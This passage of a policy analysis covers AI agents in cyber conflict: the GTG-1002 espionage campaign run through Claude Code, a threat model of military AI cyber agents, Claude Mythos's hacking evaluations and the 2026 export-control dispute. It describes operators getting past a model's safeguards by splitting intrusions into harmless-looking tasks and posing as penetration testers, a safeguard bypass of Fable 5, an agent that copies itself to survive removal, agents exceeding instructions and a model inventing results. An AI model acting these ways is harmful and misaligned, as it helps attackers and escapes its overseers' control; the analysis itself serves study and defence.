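States at the United Nations disagree mainly over whether to replace or supplement the norms with a binding treaty. Russia has proposed a convention on information security, with Belarus, Cuba, North Korea, Nicaragua, Syria and Venezuela as co-sponsors, and Iran and Pakistan also want binding rules. Supporters argue that voluntary norms cannot keep the peace, and Russia says they benefit only the states with the most advanced technology. The United States, Canada, Germany and others oppose a new treaty because they think the problem is that states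 ignore the rules they already have.

Both sides therefore complain that states do not comply with the existing norms, but they draw opposite conclusions. Brazil, Egypt, Singapore and South Africa have argued that governments can apply these norms while negotiating new ones. The working group accepted this in principle in 2022, but most states kept their positions, and Russia pressed again for binding agreements at the Global Mechanism's first session.

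Unlike the voluntary norms, a treaty could make the norm on territory a clear legal duty and oblige every government to regulate the AI companies within its borders. But it would not make attacks easier to trace, and inspectors cannot count exploits the way they count missiles. Western governments also have little reason to trust a convention whose main sponsor, Russia, they hold responsible for NotPetya. That is a fair objection to relying on Russia's promises, but it doesn't show that every binding agreement would fail.

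Binding agreements on computer crime already exist. The Council of Europe's convention has 76 parties, and the United Nations completed its own in 2024. These were easier to negotiate than Russia's proposal because most governments want to catch criminals, whereas the proposal would restrict what governments themselves do. An AI accident is closer to crime in this respect, since no state gains when a company's AI agent damages a hospital by mistake. A narrow agreement that obliges states to warn each other of such accidents therefore seems more achievable than a general treaty on cyberspace. A single state could still block it in the Global Mechanism, so a smaller group of governments might have to write the first version, as twenty governments did in 2015.

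## AI agents in state hands: the 2025 espionage campaign and the military scenario

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic found that someone was using its programming tool, Claude Code, to break into organisations in several countries. It blamed a group backed by the Chinese state, which it labelled GTG-1002, and published its findings on 13 November. The United Nations norms leave it to the victim of a cyberattack to raise the alarm, but in this case a private company did so first.

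In June of that year, two researchers at the Australian National University had warned that states would build AI agents to attack critical infrastructure and could lose control of them. GTG-1002 was stealing information, and Anthropic reported no sabotage. The campaign is still a useful test of their argument because it may be the first public case of a state handing most of an operation to an AI agent.

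### What Anthropic found

According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), GTG-1002 targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only a few successful break-ins and did not name the victims.

The operators had built a framework that split each intrusion into small tasks, each of which looked harmless by itself, and passed them to Claude. They posed as employees of security firms testing a client's defences. Most of their hacking tools were free to download, and the new part was how the framework combined them.

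Anthropic estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People picked the targets and approved the main steps, such as breaking into a network after scouting it, using stolen passwords, and choosing which data to take. In its shorter public summary, Anthropic says people made perhaps four to six of these decisions per campaign.

The percentage depends heavily on what one counts. In one example, the model worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes, so the human share of the time was probably 3% or 4%. But that leaves out the work people did to build the framework. Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called this the hardest part, according to CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He thought an operation like this would otherwise have taken a team of about ten. In its summary,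 Anthropic at first overstated the speed of the attack as thousands of requests per second, then corrected this the next day to thousands of requests, often several per second.

Claude often overstated its results and sometimes invented them, reporting passwords that did not work or presenting public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check everything it told them. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (Murray, 2025) suggests this may be why so few of the attempts succeeded.

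### An accusation that outsiders could not check

Anthropic had "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group, but did not explain in its report how it had identified the hackers, as The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025) points out. Klein later told CyberScoop that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and that its targets matched the likely aims of China's Ministry of State Security. He said the group mostly kept office hours, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday, and that there was other evidence he could not share. Working hours are easy to fake, so the case rests mainly on the overlaps, which outsiders cannot examine.

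At a Chinese Foreign Ministry press conference on November 14, 2025, spokesman Lin Jian said he was not familiar with the details, called such accusations groundless and said that China opposes hacking. A month earlier, China had made its own accusation with just as little public evidence. Its Ministry of State Security blamed the NSA for attacks on China's National Time Service Center, which provides timing for finance, power, transport and defence (Fortune, 2025). The ministry said it had proof but published none with the accusation.

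Security researchers mostly complained about missing detail in Anthropic's report. It lacked the indicators of compromise that investigators usually publish, technical traces such as the addresses of the attackers' machines. Murray pointed out that without them, other organisations could not tell whether the same campaign had hit them too. The British researcher Kevin Beaumont thought existing defences could detect the techniques Anthropic described. Jen Easterly, a former head of the American government's cybersecurity agency, credited the company for coming forward, but wanted to know how often people had stepped in and what AI had done better than ordinary tools. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research group, took the case more seriously but noted in *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks* that the operation's impact is unknown.

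Klein replied that Anthropic had given the indicators to technology firms, research laboratories and others with which it had information-sharing agreements, but had not wanted to make them public. Attackers can learn from published indicators what to change, and the group fighting Conficker had the same worry about its mailing list. But this is only a partial answer, because chemical manufacturers were among the targets and may well have no such agreement with an AI company.

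Some critics also questioned Anthropic's motives. According to The Stack, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told an American senator that he was being manipulated by people who wanted "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve their own interests. Anthropic sells AI for cyber defence, and it did use the report to recommend that use. But it also had to admit that hackers had fooled its own product, which makes it less likely that the company invented the story.

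Later evidence makes the main claim easier to believe. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes productivity gains for attackers in the last quarter of 2025, a more modest change than Anthropic reported. But Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes a suspected Russian state group that targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group's AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware, and rebuilt it if so. This time Anthropic published indicators of compromise, and Microsoft had already described one of the group's methods in July. This evidence does not prove who was behind GTG-1002, but it suggests that states use AI agents in roughly the way Anthropic had claimed.

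### A company decides whom to tell

Anthropic could see about 30 attempted intrusions and recognise them as one operation because the attackers' requests passed through its servers. A victim could see at most the intrusion into its own network. Anthropic also closed the attackers' accounts as it found them, without needing permission from a court or a foreign government.

But closing an account does not remove an intruder from a network. Anthropic found signs that GTG-1002 had passed its access to other teams, who could have stayed inside without Claude. The victims needed a warning quickly, and Anthropic decided when to give it. During its ten-day investigation, the company notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and worked with authorities. It disclosed the campaign publicly about two months after detecting it, but did not say which governments it had told or how long any victim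 had waited for a warning.

A warning on the first day might have been wrong, or might have alerted the attackers before Anthropic had found all their accounts. But waiting was also risky, since in one example Claude needed only two to six hours to search a database and copy its contents. Outsiders cannot judge whether Anthropic balanced these risks well.

Anthropic suspected a rival state, so we can't infer much from this case about how companies would treat their own country's spies. A company that caught its own government spying would face a harder choice, because it might have to break secrecy laws at home to warn a foreign victim.

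Companies can also stop attacks before they begin, as Google thinks it may have done when it discovered a criminal group's plans for a mass attack. But companies will miss many other operations, because each sees only the use of its own models. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would choose a closely monitored American model over a private one, and wondered whether the group had wanted to be seen. A simpler explanation is that Claude was better at the work. Either way, a group that cares more about secrecy would choose a private model.

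Google found evidence of a China-linked group building its own attack framework, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). Google also found a server, apparently run by a Russian speaker, with a framework that used both commercial models and models on local machines, so closing one account would probably not have stopped it. Other attackers use stolen accounts. Anthropic describes criminals who used one victim's access key for about three weeks.

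Attribution is becoming harder too. Investigators used to treat an attacker's skill as a sign of government involvement, but Anthropic no longer considers that sign reliable. According to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, an operation run partly by Chinese undergraduates found more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month. A government that found one of those exploits in its military networks could easily attribute a student's attack to a hostile state.

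### The warning about military agents

In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) define a military AI cyber agent as a fully autonomous AI agent that plans and carries out cyber operations. They knew of no public evidence that anyone had used one. They argue that states will soon be able to build such agents, will aim them at critical infrastructure and may then be unable to stop them.

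Dubber and Lazar divide a cyberattack into seven stages, using a model from the arms company Lockheed Martin, and find that AI tools could already handle the first six with little or no help. The tools were weaker at the last stage, in which the attacker decides what to do inside the network, and nobody had yet joined them into one reliable system. In their example, a state orders its AI agent to disrupt another country's election. The agent breaks into the electoral commission's network, learns from stolen documents that staff print the voter rolls a week before the vote, and wipes the data the day before printing.

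They expect states to target infrastructure because a state can coerce a rival by threatening its electricity, fuel or water. Some states may also want a "dead hand", a system that retaliates automatically if an enemy destroys the government or cuts it off from the internet. This would appeal most to smaller powers that cannot afford nuclear weapons. Competition would then push states to deploy their agents before testing them properly.

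The agent becomes a global danger if its owners lose control of it. Unlike a drone, which runs out of fuel and ammunition, it can copy itself. It could spread copies through many countries, or divide its model among many machines and store duplicates of each piece elsewhere to replace any that defenders remove. If it made 1,000 copies and defenders had a 99% chance of finding each one, an average of ten would survive. Dubber and Lazar think removing such an agent completely could mean re-engineering large parts of the world's telecommunications. Until then, it could keep attacking power, water and fuel systems.

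They blame two groups of researchers for overlooking this. AI safety researchers mostly discussed loss of control in connection with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and were vague about how it would cause harm. This made it easy to conclude that the problem could wait. Military ethicists concentrated on "killer robots" and on who is responsible when a machine kills. They paid less attention to machines that nobody can stop, perhaps because a robot soon stops without supplies.

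The criticism was largely fair in 2025. Brundage and colleagues, for instance, had left out accidents. It is less fair now because a Just Security article by IAPS researchers describes the incentives for states to build similar agents.

### How the argument fares against the evidence

GTG-1002 strengthens the claim that states can build such agents. Its framework did much of the integration that Dubber and Lazar had found missing, and it worked against real organisations three months after they wrote. In November 2026 Google reported the first attackers it had seen who found and exploited flaws with no human in the loop. Their framework compared programs before and after a patch to see what the maker had fixed, which is easier than finding a zero-day. At least in Anthropic's cases, attackers did this without the most capable models. The company found no malicious cyber activity on Claude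 Mythos, its more powerful model.

Unreliable agents are more useful to spies than to armies. Suppose, for illustration, that an intrusion takes ten steps and an agent has an 80% chance of completing each. It will succeed against a given target about 11% of the time (0.8^10), so a spy group that tries 30 targets can expect about three successes. An army that needs a particular power grid to fail on a particular night has only that 11% chance, though it would rise to about 60% if the agent's success rate per step improved to 95%. Moderate progress could therefore make agents that are already useful for spying reliable enough for military use.

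The campaign gives much less support to the claim about infrastructure. Copying a chemical plant's files doesn't stop the plant from running, even if some governments may count banks and chemical plants as critical. CNAS (2025), an American security research institute, says cyberattacks played only a modest role in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine because a sophisticated attack takes months of planning and thousands of hours of labour. It thinks AI could remove this obstacle. Klein's estimate that the campaign would have needed about ten people suggests that AI has begun to do so. The FBI also warned in November 2026 that attackers had used ARTEX, a freely available agent tool, against energy and health care organisations since at least August, although getting into an energy company is much easier than damaging its equipment.

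The campaign provides no evidence about loss of control. The attackers used Claude as a service and never had a copy that could spread. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is better evidence that agents can exceed their instructions.

Dubber and Lazar argue that even a large model could escape notice, citing thefts of hundreds of gigabytes, such as those from AT&T and the health insurer Anthem, that nobody noticed in time. These thefts show that a model could move unseen, but it also has to run somewhere, and frontier models need expensive chips. In 2026 Google's investigators dealt with attackers who stole computing power and AI access from cloud customers. The fraudulent charges sometimes passed $100,000 in a day and in the worst cases reached $1 million before anyone stopped them, so owners do notice this kind of theft, but slowly. Dubber and Lazar also concede that a model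 divided among distant machines would run slowly, though they expect a solution within a few years.

### What states gain from restraint

Dubber and Lazar give too little weight to a state's selfish reasons for keeping its agent under control. A state that destroys a rival's grid invites retaliation and loses the intelligence it was gathering through its access to the network. An agent that spreads by itself may also damage the state's own companies, as NotPetya did in Russia.

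GTG-1002's operators kept the main decisions for themselves, even though waiting for approval slowed them down. Anthropic's evidence fits two explanations. If they did so only because Claude was unreliable, the approvals will disappear as models improve, but better models may not change much if the operators were afraid of causing a diplomatic crisis.

A dead hand looks like a poor weapon even for a small state. A deterrent works only if the rival believes in it, but proving that the agent could enter the rival's grid would also show the rival which flaws to patch. A broken undersea cable might look like an enemy attack and set the agent off, starting a war that neither side wanted. Still, a government that expects to fall in the first hours of a war might accept that risk.

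Dubber and Lazar reject an international ban on these agents. They point out that cyberweapons are cheap and easy to deny, that inspectors cannot examine an exploit without making it useless, and that leaked code becomes available to anyone, as EternalBlue did. They also fear that a ban would make defenders complacent, though they offer no evidence for this.

These are good arguments against relying on a ban on building agents, because a state that secretly broke the ban would gain an advantage. They are weaker against a narrower promise to require human approval for any destructive step and to rule out automatic retaliation. Other states could not easily verify that promise either, but a state would have less reason to break it, because keeping it would also protect the state from its own agent. Nuclear weapons provide a partial precedent. Dubber and Lazar themselves note that nuclear-armed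 states have publicly indicated a shared preference for keeping AI out of launch decisions.

### Proposed countermeasures

To keep military agents from spreading, Dubber and Lazar want states to stop leaking stolen cyberweapons and to keep such agents away from proxy groups. They also want researchers to weigh the risks before publishing powerful models or code. The advice to researchers has come late for attack frameworks, since Anthropic reports that publicly available ones now reproduce much of what GTG-1002 built, but it is still useful for the models that run them.

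They also call for research into software that spots unusual behaviour on a network, tools that track an agent's copies, and decoys that trap the agent or feed it false data. GTG-1002 gives some reason to try decoys. Claude sometimes mistook public information for an important discovery, so a fake database might have fooled it.

Their advice on infrastructure is the least original, as they admit, but also the most dependable. They recommend that operators divide their networks into separate parts, keep manual controls for water and power, and store essential records offline. Like tested backups, these measures help whatever the cause of an attack, so they are worth paying for even if no state ever loses control of an agent.

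## Claude Mythos and the question of who may use it

GTG-1002 used a product that anyone could buy, and Anthropic could close the group's accounts only after the break-ins had begun. On 7 April 2026, the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not sell to the general public. Anthropic reported that the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company staged access, giving the model first to organisations that maintain important software so that they could fix flaws in it before attackers had a similar model.

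Mythos is a general-purpose model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, regards Mythos's hacking ability as a by-product of broader gains in reasoning, coding and working without supervision, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. If so, any company that builds a good enough general model will have to decide who may use it, even if the company never intended the model to be able to hack.

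### A 32-step attack on a simulated company

The best public evidence on Mythos comes from a simulated company network that AISI calls The Last Ones. The network has about 20 computers, and taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

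AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3. With so few attempts, that rise could easily be chance. But the newer version also finished a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had finished it before. Cooling Tower involves the kind of equipment that runs industrial plants. The first version of Mythos had got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so its failure revealed little about whether it could attack that equipment.

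The simulations were easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI told the model to attack and gave it access to the network, so it did not have to find a way in. The designers had built in a route to the goal. There were no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos could take over small, weakly defended networks by itself, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

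Defenders could greatly reduce a model's chance of success. Suppose they have a 5% chance of detecting and removing the intruder at each of the 32 steps. The chance that it gets through all of them without being removed is 0.95^32, or about 19%. A model that succeeds in 60% of attempts without defenders would then succeed in about 12%.

Some people thought Anthropic was exaggerating. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports one of their arguments, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber tests. GPT-5.5, which AISI tested within weeks of Mythos, also finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. These results are good evidence that Mythos was not unique, but they don't make it any less capable. They also mean that Anthropic was restricting an ability that a competitor already had.

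### Faster than the trend

AISI also gives models shorter exercises, measuring the length of each by the time a human expert would need. It estimates the length of task that each model completes 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or about 5.9-fold growth a year.

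Mythos and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI does not know whether they were an exception or the start of a faster trend, partly because its tasks had become too easy. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos solved all six every time. AISI had also timed people on little more than a third of the tasks, so most of the human times were experts' estimates.

By December 2026, AISI had built a harder test. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated research company with modern protections and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. Two later OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into it in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A GPT-6.2 Astra run typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The models devised new techniques and built their own tools,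 which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations.

Zero Energy still had no security staff to respond to an alarm. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards and a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, and a mistake in the network's setup let the models skip part of the intended work. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up, but not proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

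*Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an evaluation by the security company Irregular, is a little more reassuring. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but not in fully hardened ones. The model scored 52% on avoiding detection, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Models seem to be improving much faster at breaking in than at hiding, so it is still worth paying people to watch networks and respond to alarms.

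### Ten thousand flaws and 75 patches

Anthropic called its staged-access programme Project Glasswing. It began with about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the security company CrowdStrike. On 2 June, Anthropic announced about 150 more in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), spread across over 15 countries and industries such as power, water and health care. It chose organisations whose software many others depend on, and estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first.

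Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic's AI models further strains alliances* (2026) puts the number of institutions with access at 200, in 15 countries. Even if the number of countries was somewhat higher, governments and companies in well over 150 of the UN's 193 member states had no direct access. They benefit when Microsoft or Apple repairs a product they use, but they cannot use Mythos to check software that matters only in their own countries. M.E.Doc, the tax program through which NotPetya spread, was essential in Ukraine and little known elsewhere, so a programme built around global suppliers could easily have missed it.

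Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May the members had already found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that they or Anthropic rated high or critical, the two most serious grades. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic also used Mythos to search for flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Volunteers maintain many of these projects, and repairs there went much more slowly.

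| Open-source flaws, to 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by Mythos | 6,202 |
| Of these, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Found to be real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Independent security firms did most of the checking, which makes these figures more believable than a company's unchecked claims about its own product. About nine in ten of the reported flaws they checked were real. If the rest are real at the same rate, Mythos had found nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws in open-source code, and maintainers had patched about 2% of them.

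Anthropic says the number of patches is low partly because maintainers had not had long to respond and some patches go unannounced. It also admits that its reports added work to a system that was already overloaded. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked the company to report more slowly. Businesses using a weaker public Claude model patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they were repairing their own code and did not have to wait for a volunteer.

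Finding many vulnerabilities at once creates a problem for coordinated disclosure. By convention, the finder publishes a vulnerability 90 days after reporting it, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. The deadline gives slow software makers a reason to act, but it works less well when one finder sends hundreds of reports to people who cannot work any faster. The finder must then either publish flaws that have no patch or keep them secret for longer, while attackers may be finding them too.

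The members had at first signed confidentiality agreements, but in May Anthropic let them share their findings outside the programme, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*. This matters when many products share a flawed component, because a company that finds the flaw can warn the other companies that use it and help protect their customers.

### The order of 12 June

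On 9 June Anthropic released a new model in two forms. Fable 5 was for the public and had filters to block requests that looked like hacking. Mythos 5 was the same model with fewer safeguards, and only trusted Glasswing members could use it. Three days later, the US Commerce Department sent the company a letter ordering it to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the department had sent the letter.

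The letter cited national security but gave no details, as Anthropic complained that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later gave a fuller account. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. The government issued the directive after learning of their report.

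The method amounted to asking the model to read code and fix its flaws, which is also what a defender would ask. Anthropic tested older and weaker models, including some from its competitors, and found that they could identify the same flaws. It argued that if governments applied this standard to everyone, no company could release a new frontier model. These are the claims of a company that was losing money in the dispute, but outsiders can test the one about weaker models. The government never published its evidence.

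The order was also legally novel. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had previously held that using software over the internet was not an export. One of the rules the department now relied on concerns military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the order covered every foreigner in the world. A customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside.

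On 26 June the government let a group of trusted American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon method in more than 99% of cases, although it also blocked more harmless requests. The company promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, but was still negotiating to give Mythos 5 to its foreign partners when the controls ended. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome "a fragile truce".

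America's allies had no warning. European policymakers and security experts reacted within days, as G7 leaders gathered for a summit, according to Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) lists Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands among those who called for Europe to control its own AI. These politicians agree on little else. A European Commission spokesman said such measures should not discriminate against partners, in an account carried by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. Kim (2026), in *Mythos Export Controls?*, describes allies realising that the United States could cut them off whenever it chose.

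Their worry is reasonable, because a hospital or bank abroad that uses an American model to search for flaws can lose that protection in an evening without being told why. The order did not help American defenders, who also lost Mythos 5 for two weeks, and it did not affect attackers who used other models.

There is still a good case for letting governments stop a dangerous release, and Anthropic accepts it, provided that the law sets out a fair and open procedure. An agreed way of judging how serious a bypass is would help, and Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google began drafting one after the dispute. It would score each bypass on how much it adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests were right, the Amazon method would score close to zero on the first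 criterion.

### What a head start is worth

Staged access can reduce the number of machines still exposed when attackers get an equally capable model. Suppose a defender's model finds a flaw on day 0, the maker issues a patch on day 30, and the number of unpatched machines then halves every 30 days. If attackers get their model on day 120, after three halvings, 12.5% of the machines are still exposed. If they get it on day 210, after six halvings, about 1.6% are still exposed. For a product on a million machines, the extra 90 days would reduce the number of targets from 125,000 to about 16,000.

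These dates match an estimate by AISI. An open-weight model can be downloaded and run by anyone, beyond its developer's control. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two leading Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models. The Chinese models were 4 to 7 months behind on cyber tasks, down from a gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. In the example, each month that defenders lose doubles the number of exposed machines, so a lead of four months instead of six leaves four times as many machines exposed.

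The result also depends on how quickly people make and install the patch.

| Patch issued | Unpatched machines halve every | Exposed on day 120 | Exposed on day 210 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 30 | 30 days | 12.5% | 1.6% |
| Day 90 | 30 days | 50% | 6.3% |
| Day 30 | 90 days | 50% | 25% |

The first row is probably too optimistic. About three months after Microsoft patched the flaw that Conficker used, an estimated 30% of Windows machines still lacked the patch. Attackers can also work out a flaw from its patch, as the group that Google reported in November 2026 did. If they do, the danger begins on day 30 and the head start helps much less. However, other defences may still protect an unpatched machine.

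The length of the lead is uncertain too. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about 8 months behind, but it measured all abilities, not only hacking. UK AISI and CAISI then jointly tested Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model released in July, little more than three months after Anthropic announced Mythos. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model finished The Last Ones once in 10 attempts.

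The two models are not equally capable, despite this one success. Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, about the same as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released five months earlier. In a separate test of 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never produced an exploit that would let an attacker run any code they chose, while the best closed models did so for about 20. But its safeguards did not block its attempts, and an attacker can run a downloaded model as many times as they can afford. If each attempt on a weakly defended network has an independent 10% chance of success, there is an 88% chance that at least one of twenty attempts will succeed.

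### Should anyone hold such a model back?

The case for staged access is that it gave defenders time and they used it. The 271 flaws in Firefox have been fixed, whatever attackers can do next year. The programmer Simon Willison, who has no part in Glasswing, thought the restriction was needed (Willison 2026, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Mythos, which is also encouraging, though the company was checking its own customers. But restricting access does not prevent accidents like the break-in at Hugging Face, where the developer itself was running the agents.

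Staged access can include many users. IAPS describes three versions of "differential access": promoting a model widely among defenders, managing who gets it, and denying it to everyone by default. Its researchers think developers should favour defenders even in the strictest version. Glasswing is between the second and the third. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers will eventually need such tools.

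The first objection is that the programme leaves poorer countries exposed. They often patch more slowly, and in the last row of the table a quarter of the machines are still open to attack after seven months. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, examined 24 countries' public arrangements for dealing with AI risks and found that fewer than 30% had a stable system for reporting incidents and near misses. The sample is not representative, but countries outside it are unlikely to be much better prepared.

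Releasing Mythos to everyone would not have solved this. Criminals attacking a water company with no security staff would gain far more from the model than the company would. The objection instead supports a wider programme that includes national emergency response teams from countries with no large software companies. The programme would also need to provide people to help install patches, because a ministry that can repair only ten flaws in its tax software gains little from a model that finds 500. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh also want more countries to share in testing tools and methods.

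Critics can also object that Anthropic, a private company that nobody elected, made a public decision about which hospitals, banks and governments could protect themselves first. It also profits from a reputation for building models too powerful to sell. The objection is right, but the June order shows that handing the decision to a government is not enough. The Commerce Department acted without notice or published evidence, and its first exemption left out every foreign organisation. Published criteria and a way to appeal would improve the process whether a company or a government decides. A foreign partner would also need some assurance that it will not suddenly lose access, which only the American government can give.

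The last objection is that staged access will stop working once open models have similar abilities. This is true, and Anthropic agrees. In June it expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. Once such a model is public, nobody can recall it. This limits how long a restriction is useful, but it isn't a reason to forgo one. The value of a five-month delay depends almost entirely on whether people read the reports and patch their systems during it.

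Four to seven months after April is between August and November 2026. This is only a rough guide, because AISI warns that open models may not repeat Mythos's jump on the same schedule. In October, makers of widely used software disclosed so many critical flaws that people began to call the month "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) thought that the cyber risks of AI had started to materialise. Defenders' searches can cause a wave of disclosures as easily as attacks can, so the October disclosures don't prove that open models did the damage. Lambert saw the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system was working, and expected the rise in reported flaws to take a long time to level off.

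## Shared warnings and joint testing among allied states

On 22 June 2026, while the American order against Anthropic was still in force, the cyber security agencies of five allied countries published a joint warning about frontier models. Because of that order, citizens of the four countries other than the United States had just lost access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The five allies share secrets about hackers every day, and all but one belong to a network of government institutes that test AI models together. Groups like these can act faster than the United Nations because they have fewer members, who already trust each other, but most countries don't belong to them.

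### The warning of 22 June

*The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026) is a three-page statement from the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. Six officials signed it. Four run their countries' national cyber security centres: Stephanie Crowe (Australia), Rajiv Gupta (Canada), Catriona Robinson (New Zealand) and Richard Horne (Britain). Nick Andersen, the acting head of the American government's cybersecurity agency, and David Imbordino, the NSA's cybersecurity director, signed for the United States.

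The agencies predicted that frontier models would exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote, but they did not specify what would happen in that time. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* took this to mean that the public would have advanced hacking models within the year. It also noted that the officials cited no classified evidence, so readers could not tell whether the agencies knew more than everyone else.

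The officials advised business leaders to take five actions: disconnect systems that don't need to be online, install patches faster, deal with software that its maker no longer supports, limit who can reach critical systems, and rehearse the response to a break-in. They also recommended using AI to find flaws and spot intruders. Reuters' *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns that new AI models pose urgent cyber* (2026) said the statement gave few details and mostly repeated standard advice, and the officials admitted the five actions were not new.

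Repeating old advice can still be useful. Before the NotPetya attack, Maersk had budgeted for a network redesign but never carried it out. A warning addressed to company boards could help security managers in that position get the work done.

The omissions are more serious. The officials did not ask AI developers to take specific steps, such as testing models before release or telling a foreign government when an agent has escaped. They offered no help to countries outside the alliance and made no promise about vulnerabilities that their agencies keep secret, as the NSA did with the one behind EternalBlue. They also urged companies to defend themselves with AI while the American order was keeping Anthropic's two newest models out of use.

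The five governments' statement only partly counts as early coordination. It came before any global catastrophe, but nine months after GTG-1002 used Claude to break into organisations and more than two months after Anthropic announced Mythos. It is also a warning that does not commit the governments to anything. The alliance's routine for sharing threat information is a better example of early coordination, because it existed before any of these models.

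### A network of ten members

The network of AI institutes began earlier relative to the danger. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) traces it to the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England. Britain and the United States set up the first government institutes for AI safety around the time of that summit. At the next summit, in Seoul in 2024, ten countries and the European Union signed an agreement to connect such institutes, but China did not.

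The network started in November 2024, ten months before Anthropic detected GTG-1002. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Counting every EU country, they include 35 of the 193 UN member states.

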